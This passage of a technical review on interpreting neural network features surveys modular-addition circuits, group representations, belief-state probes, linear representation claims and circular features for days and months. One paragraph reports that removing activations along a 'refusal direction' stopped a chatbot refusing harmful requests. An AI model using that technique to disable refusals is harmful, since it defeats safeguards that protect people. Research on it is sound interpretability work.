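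The counts do not transfer to language models. Apart from noise, XOR has only four inputs, so a wrong circuit has few chances to fail, while a language model must handle vastly more inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute up to four logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, which suggests that a network with many tasks has less room for alternatives. But a larger network has far more possible circuits, and researchers usually accept circuits that match a language model only approximately, so more of them pass. The experiments do establish that a circuit can pass the usual tests without being unique. A claim to have found "the" circuit for a behaviour needs separate evidence, such as a failed search for a different circuit.

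## Experiments on small networks trained on tasks with known algebra

XOR has so few inputs that thousands of descriptions can fit one small network that computes it. Some larger tasks follow algebraic rules that leave a network fewer ways to solve them, and researchers have described networks trained on these tasks in much more detail. The most studied task is addition modulo p, in which the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wrap around like the hours on a clock with p hours.

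### Addition as rotation

Give each number a the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and full turns make no difference, just as multiples of p make no difference to the remainder. A network can score each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4, the score is 1 for c = 2, 0.31 for c = 1 and c = 3, and −0.81 for c = 0 and c = 4.

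The network can compute this score from the cosine and sine of each angle. If x and y are the angles of a and b, the addition formulas give

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

and if z is the angle of c, the score is cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z. The last step is linear in cos(x + y) and sin(x + y), so one matrix can do it for all answers at once. Only the products in the addition formulas need a nonlinear operation.

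With a large p, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the next best. For p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and the runner-up scores about 0.9985. Because 113 is prime, changing the frequency changes which wrong answer comes second but not the size of the gap. Adding the scores for several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another. The table uses the frequencies of the modular-addition transformer from the first section, with equal weights.

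| Frequencies | Score of the right answer | Highest score of a wrong answer | Gap per frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 |
| 14 and 35 | 2 | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 5 | 2.59 | 0.48 |
| all 56 | 56 | −0.5 | 1.01 |

### A nearly complete description

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained this transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. They found that its initial vector for each number contained the cosines and sines of the number's angles at a few frequencies. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum's angle, and the final matrices turn them into scores for the possible answers. Combining the cosines and sines requires multiplication, which an attention head can do because its output is a weight times a vector, and both depend on the input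 numbers.

Several measurements support the description. The matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 scores is almost exactly a combination of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. A sum of five cosine formulas explains 95% of the variance in the scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the neurons with formulas that each involve a single frequency, the loss rose by only 3%. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than guessing.

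Keeping only the five frequencies in the scores reduced the loss by 70%. This is good evidence that the network relies on them, but it also means the description leaves out small errors that the network makes. The description predicts the network's answers very accurately and its exact scores less accurately.

Knowing the algorithm also let researchers follow its development. The network memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 steps, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low until around step 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. Such a late jump is called grokking. The scores restricted to the five frequencies had been improving for thousands of steps before the jump, which came when weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

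Four more training runs produced the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, and these differed from run to run. The task doesn't favour any particular frequencies, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor modulo 113 preserves all the sums and only exchanges frequencies. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 frequencies. So even in this favourable case, the task doesn't determine the full description of the network, and one has to read the choice of frequencies from the weights.

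### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the "clock" and argued that other networks use a different one. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed, equal attention weights. With fixed weights, attention can add vectors but not multiply them.

The second network appeared to average the two points on the circle. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza, and its direction is half the angle of the sum, or the exact opposite. To recover the full angle, the network has to double the midpoint's angle t, and absolute values are enough for this because

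|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Two ReLU neurons compute an absolute value, since |z| = σ(z) + σ(−z). The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two inputs are further apart on the circle, so the score of answer c becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For p = 5 and k = 1, these are the scores for three pairs of inputs whose sum is 2.

| Inputs | Clock score of the right answer | Pizza score of the right answer | Pizza lead over the runner-up |
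|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

If p is even, two inputs can lie exactly opposite each other. Their midpoint is then the centre of the circle and contains no information about the sum. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that inputs opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, it answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly, and with three circles it answered 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention answered every pair correctly with three circles.

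For each of the isolated circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The researchers also trained transformers with attention strengths between the two extremes. These tended to use the pizza algorithm when attention was weaker and the clock when it was stronger. The boundary was fairly sharp, and it moved towards stronger attention in wider networks.

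Most of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description well. By the researchers' strict criterion, the embeddings formed circles in only 34% of the one-layer transformers and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The researchers left these algorithms for later study.

### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposed that all these networks follow a common template based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its remainder modulo 91 = 7 × 13. For example, the only number below 91 with remainders 3 and 10 is 10. A neuron with frequency 13 can supply the remainder of an input a modulo 7, because cos(2π · 13a/91) =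 cos(2πa/7).

The numbers with a given remainder form a coset. When the modulus is prime, no frequency divides the numbers into smaller cosets, but a neuron still switches on for numbers that are close together on its circle. At frequency 14 modulo 113, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105. McCracken and colleagues call a set of such neighbouring numbers an approximate coset. In their template, each frequency gives higher scores to the numbers in an approximate coset that contains the right answer, and the number that all these sets share gets the highest total score.

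They also proved that the number of random frequencies needed for a good gap grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six frequencies are enough to give a gap of at least 0.1 per frequency with 90% probability when the modulus is 113, and 13 are enough when it is a million. In their experiments, the number of frequencies in clock, pizza and plain feed-forward networks also grew logarithmically with the modulus. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, all the architectures tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets.

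The template doesn't specify how a network computes the features. McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits could be two ways of implementing it, so their claim is compatible with that of Zhong and colleagues. Because the template is less detailed than a description of either circuit, it applies to more networks but predicts less about each one.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that clock networks do not occur naturally. They analysed a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In a clock network, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency should form a circle, and all pairs of numbers with the same sum should map to the same point. In both networks, the inputs instead formed a filled disc, as expected for the pizza algorithm, and two dimensions explained more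 than 99% of the variance.

They also proved that the clock is impossible if each neuron's input has the form

cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + ψ)

and the phases φ and ψ follow the same distribution. But this assumption does most of the work, because a clock's neurons would receive cos(2πk(a + b)/p), which is not a sum of a term in a and a term in b. The measurements are therefore the stronger argument. If they hold generally, the neurons do most of the multiplication even where attention could do it. The two kinds of network still differ in their outputs, since Zhong and colleagues found that the right answer's score depended much more on a − b in the pizza network.

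### Networks that compose permutations

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, which is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, in which the order of the operations matters. Swapping the objects in places 1 and 2, and then those in places 2 and 3, moves the first object to place 3, but doing the swaps in reverse order moves it to place 2.

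A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, with a separate representation for each frequency. A representation is irreducible if it does not split into smaller independent parts, and all others are combinations of irreducible ones.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use representations to compose the operations of any finite group. The network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of the two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by

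trace( ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹ )

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest for the identity matrix, which is the result when c is the right answer.

A rearrangement of five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 table with a 1 in row i and column j if it moves the object in place j to place i, and zeros elsewhere. The trace of this table is the number of objects that stay in place. Subtracting 1 gives the trace of a smaller, irreducible representation called the standard representation. The right answer therefore scores 4, and an answer one swap away from it scores 2. Another representation, the sign, is 1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number.

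In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Keeping only this part of the scores reduced the test loss by 70%. Networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues therefore found evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles, but against strong universality, which would require the same features and circuits in every network.

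In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined networks trained under the same conditions but, according to McCracken and colleagues, found circuits based on cosets instead of matrix multiplication. One coset, for example, contains the 24 rearrangements that move the object in place 5 to place 2. If b moves an object from place 5 to place 2, and a moves whatever is in place 2 to place 4, a network could use cosets to work out that the combination moves the object from place 5 to place 4.

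The two accounts are hard to distinguish by looking at the embeddings. Each entry of the 5 × 5 table is 1 for exactly the rearrangements in one coset, so an embedding that contains the standard representation also contains, up to constants, information about these cosets. The accounts differ over what the hidden layer does with this information.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, found further structure in such networks and gave a more complete account that draws on both earlier ones. They found that the networks are approximately equivariant in each input, meaning that applying a group operation to one input shifts the scores in nearly the same way as it shifts the correct answer. They also tested the accounts by trying to turn them into short proofs of a network's accuracy, which the earlier accounts alone did not make possible. The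 earlier accounts had passed tests based on variance explained and on removing components, so those tests were not strict enough to reveal that the accounts were incomplete.

### Why training produces these features

It is easiest to see why sinusoidal neurons solve modular addition if each neuron squares its input. Let θ = 2πk/p, and give a neuron the input cos(θa − α) + cos(θb − β) and the output weight cos(θc − α − β). Squaring the input produces the product

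2 cos(θa − α) cos(θb − β) = cos(θ(a + b) − α − β) + cos(θ(a − b) − α + β)

along with terms that involve only a or only b. If many neurons have phases α and β spread evenly around the circle, everything except the first cosine averages out after multiplication by the output weight. What remains is

½ cos(θ(a + b − c))

which is the required score. No neuron computes it alone, but the group of neurons with the same frequency does. The condition that makes it work is that each neuron's output phase equals the sum of its input phases.

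*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that the main phases of ReLU networks add up in the same way, and that their input weights are close to square waves, which switch between two values. This was largely true even of networks trained with so many wrong labels that they failed to generalise. An idealised model built from the phases of one such network reached 95.8% accuracy, while the network itself reached 0.40%. The idealised model therefore describes a structure in the weights, but does not accurately describe what the network does.

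Networks may learn sinusoidal features because these maximize the margin, which is the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer for weights of a given size. In *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, for networks with one hidden layer of this squaring type, the solution with the largest margin uses every frequency. The last row of the table above makes this plausible, since every wrong answer gets the same low score when all 56 frequencies are used.

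McCracken and colleagues confirmed that feed-forward networks with one hidden layer use all the frequencies if each input number has its own input unit. Adding a second hidden layer or trainable embeddings reduced the frequencies used to a handful. They do not know why, and they find it striking that such questions remain open about a task as well understood as addition.

*Alternating Gradient Flows*, by Kunin and colleagues and discussed in the first section, addresses how training reaches the best solution in squaring networks that start from very small weights. In their approximation, training alternates between long periods in which inactive neurons align with the most useful feature and short periods in which that feature grows. For modular addition, the network learns one frequency at a time, starting with those strongest in the input encoding. *Sequential Group Composition*, by Marchetti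 and colleagues (2026), extends the analysis to other finite groups, where networks with one hidden layer learn one irreducible representation at a time.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows networks with one hidden layer from the start of training to the final algorithm, which it describes as a majority vote among frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this theoretical analysis presupposes that frequencies are relevant, because it writes the weights in terms of them from the beginning. It argues that earlier work had not fully explained why gradient-based training would learn frequencies from the data.

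### Predicting activations from an observer's beliefs

Another way to predict a network's activations uses probability instead of group theory. A hidden Markov process has several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can calculate how likely each state is and update the result after every token. This list of state probabilities is the observer's belief, and it contains everything in the past tokens that is relevant to future ones.

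Suppose a machine repeats three steps: it emits 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 at random. An observer who does not know where in the cycle the machine starts would at first be uncertain which step comes next.

| Tokens seen | Next step emits 0 | Next step emits 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
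| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after it. That second token is certain to be 0 after the sequence 0, 1, but has a 25% chance of being 0 after 1, 0. A network that stored only its prediction for the next token would not distinguish the two sequences.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers do distinguish them. They trained small transformers to predict the tokens of known hidden Markov processes, without giving them any information about the states. For each sequence, they calculated the ideal observer's belief and then fitted a linear map from the activations h to the beliefs:

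belief ≈ Ah + b

choosing A and b to make the average squared error as small as possible. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. For one of the processes, the possible beliefs form an intricate fractal in this triangle, and the linear map recovered the same fractal from the activations. It could also separate beliefs that lead to the same next-token prediction.

The researchers derived the shape from the process before looking at any activations, which makes the result more convincing than a pattern found by searching them. The fit also improves during training, so the architecture alone does not explain it. However, a linear probe cannot show that the network uses these beliefs.

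If several independent machines produce the data together, the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of machines. Five machines with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a belief about all of them takes 242 numbers. An observer can instead keep a separate belief about each machine, which takes only 5 × 2 = 10 numbers. According to *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), transformers learn the separate beliefs and represent them in perpendicular subspaces, even when they have ample dimensions for the joint belief.

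When the data did not divide into independent parts, the transformers in these experiments first learned an approximation that treated the parts as independent, then gradually used more dimensions to correct the errors. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied two machines that influence each other and found that a linear map could recover the beliefs about both. After 50,000 training steps, the map explained at least 99.2% of the variance.

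### Tasks without exact symmetry

The descriptions of modular addition depend heavily on symmetry. Increasing a by 1 and decreasing b by 1 never changes the answer, and no number has a special role apart from 0. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) uses such symmetries to predict how a network will arrange its embeddings for several kinds of modular arithmetic. In multiplication modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then they repeat. If we arrange these numbers around a circle in this order, multiplying two of them means adding their angles, as adding two numbers does in modular addition.

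Most of language has no comparable rule. Replacing one word with another usually changes some predictions and not others, so we can't use group theory to list the possible features in advance. Days of the week and months are partial exceptions, and researchers have found that language models arrange them in circles. But as with the word-based toy networks in the previous section, the months may form a circle because of how often they occur together, without the network using the circle for addition.

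The belief-state method requires a known process with few enough hidden states to calculate the observer's beliefs, but it doesn't require symmetry. Nobody knows a process that generates natural language, and if one exists, it probably has far more hidden states than a transformer has dimensions. The networks' preference for factored representations is more promising for language, since it appeared even when the data did not divide exactly into independent parts. Language could contain many nearly independent parts, each with a manageable belief, although these experiments don't show how to find the parts when the process is unknown.

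Simon and colleagues expect a theory that works for realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. If they are right, small algebraic tasks could mislead researchers about what is typical of large models.

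## Measurements of features in trained language models

Researchers look for features in large language models by searching the activations for patterns that match properties of the text, because these models have no planted features and their tasks follow no known algebra. Most of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, up from 16 by the end of 2023.

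### Reading, changing and adding

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is really a family of claims. Three of them matter most for an activation vector h:

- **Reading:** for some vector w and number b, the value w · h + b predicts the feature. Researchers call this formula a linear probe.
- **Changing:** adding some vector v to h changes the model's output as if the feature had changed, and leaves other features alone. Researchers call v a steering vector.
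- **Adding:** h = h₀ + Σ xᵢdᵢ, where each dᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature and xᵢ is its strength.

A model can satisfy one of these conditions without satisfying another. For example, Hänni and colleagues showed that a probe can read the AND of two features from a layer with random weights. The probe can do this even if no later layer uses the AND.

The weak version of the hypothesis from the first section, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can reply that it doesn't cover the feature offered as a counterexample. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim should name one model, one layer, one feature, one dataset and a permitted error, and state whether the feature can only be read or is also used by the model.

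Results can depend heavily on the dataset. GloVe, an early method for assigning vectors to words, completed 75% of the analogies in one test (such as "man is to woman as king is to what?") by adding and subtracting vectors, but fewer than 30% in a larger set.

The accuracy of a linear probe also depends on how the feature is defined. Researchers trained a network on records of the board game Othello, then used linear probes to read the state of the board from its activations. Probes for "black or white" were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but probes for "mine or yours" were right 99% of the time. Someone who had tried only the first pair of labels might have concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

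### Why the inner product matters

Measuring the angle between two directions requires an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The ordinary dot product is the usual choice, but training does not determine which inner product to use. As explained in the section on unique representations, models with the same predictions can have final vectors that differ by any invertible matrix, which can change the angles between them.

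Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for an inner product that fits the meanings of words. A small example shows the problem. Suppose a model has these output vectors, whose dot products with the final vector h give the words' scores:

| Word | Output vector |
|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) |
| King | (1, 1) |
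| Queen | (2, 1) |

The step from male to female is (1, 0), and the step from lower to upper case is (1, 1). The angle between these steps is 45 degrees, even though gender and capitalisation vary independently. If we add the gender step to h to change only the gender, "queen" gains 1 point over "king", but "King" also gains 1 point over "king", so a capital letter becomes more likely too.

Park and colleagues require independent concepts to be at right angles. They assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, learning its value for one concept tells us almost nothing about its value for an independent one. From this they derive a family of suitable inner products, the simplest of which is

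⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. For the four words,

C = [½ ¼; ¼ ¼],  C⁻¹ = [4 −4; −4 8]

with semicolons separating the rows. The two steps now have an inner product of 0. The same matrix converts the gender step into a steering vector, C⁻¹(1, 0) = (4, −4). Adding this to h gives "queen" 4 points over "king" and leaves "King" level with "king".

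The example also shows that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, although each is a list of d numbers. If we replace every activation h by Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule for converting probes into steering vectors that works for every invertible A is the one that turns every probe into zero. Researchers can use an inner product to make the conversion, but they have to choose which inner product to use.

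In a well-known example from research on refusal, a chatbot's tendency to decline harmful requests, researchers subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector to activations made the model refuse, and removing each activation's component along the vector stopped the model from refusing. The vector's length affects the first intervention but not the second. Yao and colleagues point out that the two interventions support different claims about a "refusal direction".

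Park and colleagues tested their account on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights. They collected pairs of words for 27 concepts, such as male to female, English to French, and common to rare. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the steps between paired words pointed in a common direction much more than the steps between random words did. They also steered the model's continuation of "Long live the". A weak push towards female changed the most likely next word from "king" to "Queen". A push three times as strong changed it to "queen" and removed "king" from the top five.

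This is good evidence about the output vectors but weak evidence about the rest of the model. Adding v to the final vector changes each word's score by exactly v · g(y), where g(y) is the word's output vector, so the steering result follows almost directly from how the output vectors are arranged. Park and colleagues say their work does not address the activations of intermediate layers.

Most pairs of the 27 concepts were also nearly at right angles under the new inner product, but this does not show that a model has learned which concepts are independent. In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are also nearly at right angles, typically with an overlap of only about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) reports that such right angles occur practically everywhere, including where the theory does not predict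 them. Its criticism also covers a follow-up to the 27-concept study, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the approach to more than 900 concepts such as "is an animal".

### Linear features in the middle layers

The theory of linear features is strongest for the final layer, but most experiments find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list studies that found this pattern for sentiment, political perspective, truthfulness and other features. In one model with 28 layers, for instance, probing and steering worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues consider the mismatch between theory and experiment an open problem.

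Some evidence comes from changing a model's activations as well as reading them. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, a chatbot Anthropic released in 2024, that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in its answers. This shows that the direction can influence the output, though artificially strong activations may have effects that ordinary ones do not.

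Only some of the relations that a language model learns are linear. In two models, a linear map from a country's vector to its capital's vector worked well, but the same approach failed for companies and their chief executives. Lee and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues found linear maps tended to work when the paired names often occurred together in the training data. This correlation suggests that frequency plays a part, but it does not explain the mechanism.

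### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked whether some features need more than one direction. Two directions are not enough to make a two-dimensional feature, because they might just be two ordinary features next to each other. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it in either of two ways:

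- into two statistically independent parts, as with a place's latitude and longitude in their example;
- into parts that are never active together, as with separate directions for different breeds of dog.

A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates, cos t and sin t, are not independent, since sin t must be 0 when cos t is 1, and they remain dependent however the axes are rotated.

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by the angles between them, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, days of the week, months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, days and months did the same.

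They also tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they changed only the part of the activations in the circle's plane and observed the effect on the answer. They concluded from these interventions that the circles are the basic unit of computation in these tasks. The rotation method for modular addition in the previous section shows how a network could use such a circle, but the interventions do not establish that a language model performs the same steps.

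The circles refute the claim that every feature is a single direction, but they are compatible with much of the rest of the hypothesis. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. Suppose the vectors for the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The dot product with Wednesday's vector is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative for the other days. A linear probe can therefore identify Wednesday with a threshold of 0.8, and each other day in the same way.

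The sum of Monday's and Wednesday's vectors points exactly towards Tuesday, so a model could not use this circle alone to represent both days at once. But a vector in the circle's plane can still be one term in a larger sum. Engels and colleagues therefore revise the superposition hypothesis to say that an activation is a sum of many low-dimensional features, each in its own subspace, with the subspaces nearly perpendicular to one another. They call the circles linear because each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

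### Seven points or a continuous ring

If the weekday circle represents continuous time, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should correspond to a time, perhaps midnight. Engels and colleagues found that earlier times of day shifted the activations towards the previous day and later times towards the next one. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tests this interpretation on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and argues that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

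The study averaged the activations for each day of the week over many prompts and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", it then moved the activation of the day's token along the curve in equal steps. Its main results are for Llama. With the intervention at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day's average and changed quickly between averages.

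They also measured sensitivity as the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that relates small changes at layer 2 to the resulting changes at layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier work had found that a model's ordinary activations tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, which suggests that the points between the days rarely occur.

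The pattern may arise because the vocabulary has separate words for the seven days, which could impose steps on the output. When Gupta and colleagues excluded these words from the output, the pattern weakened but did not disappear. An earlier study had reported smooth changes, but it moved the activations at layer 28, close to the output, where Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes.

The test for time of day used sentences such as "It was 3 pm on Monday", with 22 different hours. The hour affected the activations, but 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, the hour shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

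Gupta and colleagues got a clearer result from the causal test, which used prompts that ended just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving halfway towards the next day along the weekday circle had almost no effect on the predicted hour. An equally large move outside the circle's plane, in the direction that separates late from early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day mostly outside the weekday circle.

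In nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations also formed seven clusters with gaps between them. Changing the context shifted all seven together without rotating them around the circle. Uncertainty about the day mostly changed a point's distance from the circle's center.

Seven separate points can still form a two-dimensional feature, because no straight line contains more than two corners of a regular heptagon, so no single direction can replace the plane. The results of Gupta and colleagues are therefore evidence against continuity, but they do not overturn the main finding of Engels and colleagues. They also weaken the case for the common practice of treating every point on a fitted curve as a possible meaning.

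### A curve for line position

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. The study found that the character count follows a curve that lies mostly in about six of the model's dimensions.

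If counts lie on a suitably bent curve, one neuron can detect a single count, because each count is the furthest point in some direction. On a straight line, 40 lies between 39 and 41, so no threshold on a dot product can pick out 40 alone. The curve needs a few more dimensions than the line, but far fewer than one for each count.

Gurnee and colleagues report that attention heads rotate the curve for the character count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the two match when the line is nearly full. Later, the model represents its estimates of the remaining space and the length of the next word at right angles, so a straight boundary separates the cases that need a line break. Interventions on these representations supported the account. The researchers also used it to find character sequences that disrupt the count, which is a stronger test than explaining behaviour they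 had already seen.

Each dictionary direction was active for a range of counts and covered a short stretch of the curve, and these stretches overlapped. A list of the directions is correct, but it is much longer than the description "the model tracks its position in the line", and a reader would have to notice that the stretches join up.

### Circles from word statistics

In the small word-based networks of Prieto and colleagues, the months form a circle because of how often they occur together. Karkada and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such shapes mathematically. Suppose a measure of how often two months appear near each other depends only on how many months apart they are. Then every row of the 12 × 12 table of its values has the same entries, shifted by one place each time.

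Some methods for making word vectors are approximately equivalent to taking the leading eigenvectors of such a table, the lists of numbers that the table only multiplies by a constant. For a shifted table, one such list is cos(2πj/12), where j is the number of the month, because

Σⱼ c(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12), with λ = Σ_d c(d) cos(2πd/12)

The sine satisfies the same equation with the same λ. Together, the cosine and sine give each month the coordinates of a point on a circle. Suppose c is 6 for a month with itself, 5 for neighbours, and falls by 1 with each further month of separation, reaching 0 for months half a year apart. The strongest pattern is then constant and does not distinguish the months. The cosine and sine come next, with λ about 14.9, and the next strongest pattern after them has a λ of only 2. A method that keeps the strongest patterns will therefore arrange the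 months in a circle, whether or not anything later uses that arrangement.

The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. They attribute this to the many other words that also depend on the season, from which the months' positions in the year can be inferred. Their proof concerns word-embedding models, which are much simpler than transformers, but they also find the predicted structures in large language models.

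Word statistics can explain why the circle forms, and a model can still use the circle in its computation, which is what the interventions of Engels and colleagues test. However, Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represented cyclic concepts in a circle but did not use it for the computation.

### Agreement between dictionaries

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features, although they should learn the same ones if they find the model's own features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched the feature directions of one with those of the other. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on a feed-forward part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their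 features.

Dictionaries trained with the penalty from the first section agreed with each other more than dictionaries trained with TopK did, even at equal sparsity. TopK is a newer method that keeps a fixed number of the largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found disagreement in three language models and concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

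The percentage depends on how close two directions must be to count as the same. Some directions may also go unmatched because the two dictionaries divide the same content differently. One dictionary might have a direction for "dog" where the other has separate ones for "puppy" and "hound", or the two might cover the same curve with segments that start at different points. Neither difference would mean that the model's features are unstable, but someone who names the directions one by one would still get a different list from each run.

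Agreement between the two runs would not prove much by itself either. Both use the same objective and data, so they can produce the same error, such as the merged "dog" and "animal" direction described in the section on unique representations.

### Matching the neurons of separate networks

Comparing separately trained networks is harder because their neurons can come in any order. Suppose two networks both compute |x| as σ(x) + σ(−x), but with the neurons in opposite order. Averaging their weights one by one gives each neuron an input weight of 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0. If we first reorder one network's neurons to match the other's, the averaged network computes |x|.

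The usual test is whether the loss stays low along the straight line between the two sets of weights, a property called linear mode connectivity. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa gave algorithms for reordering one network's neurons to match the other's, and connected two separately trained image classifiers without a rise in loss. The algorithms worked best for wide networks, and the paper also gives a counterexample showing that reordering is not always enough.

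Later researchers tried to make reordering unnecessary by giving each neuron a fixed role. They replaced each weight matrix W by

F + D ∘ W

where F and D contain fixed numbers and ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. With a suitable F and D, no two neurons are interchangeable any more. Some versions of this made separately trained networks line up without reordering, and others did not. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, explain the failures by the inputs that a layer receives, which usually fill only a small part of the available space.

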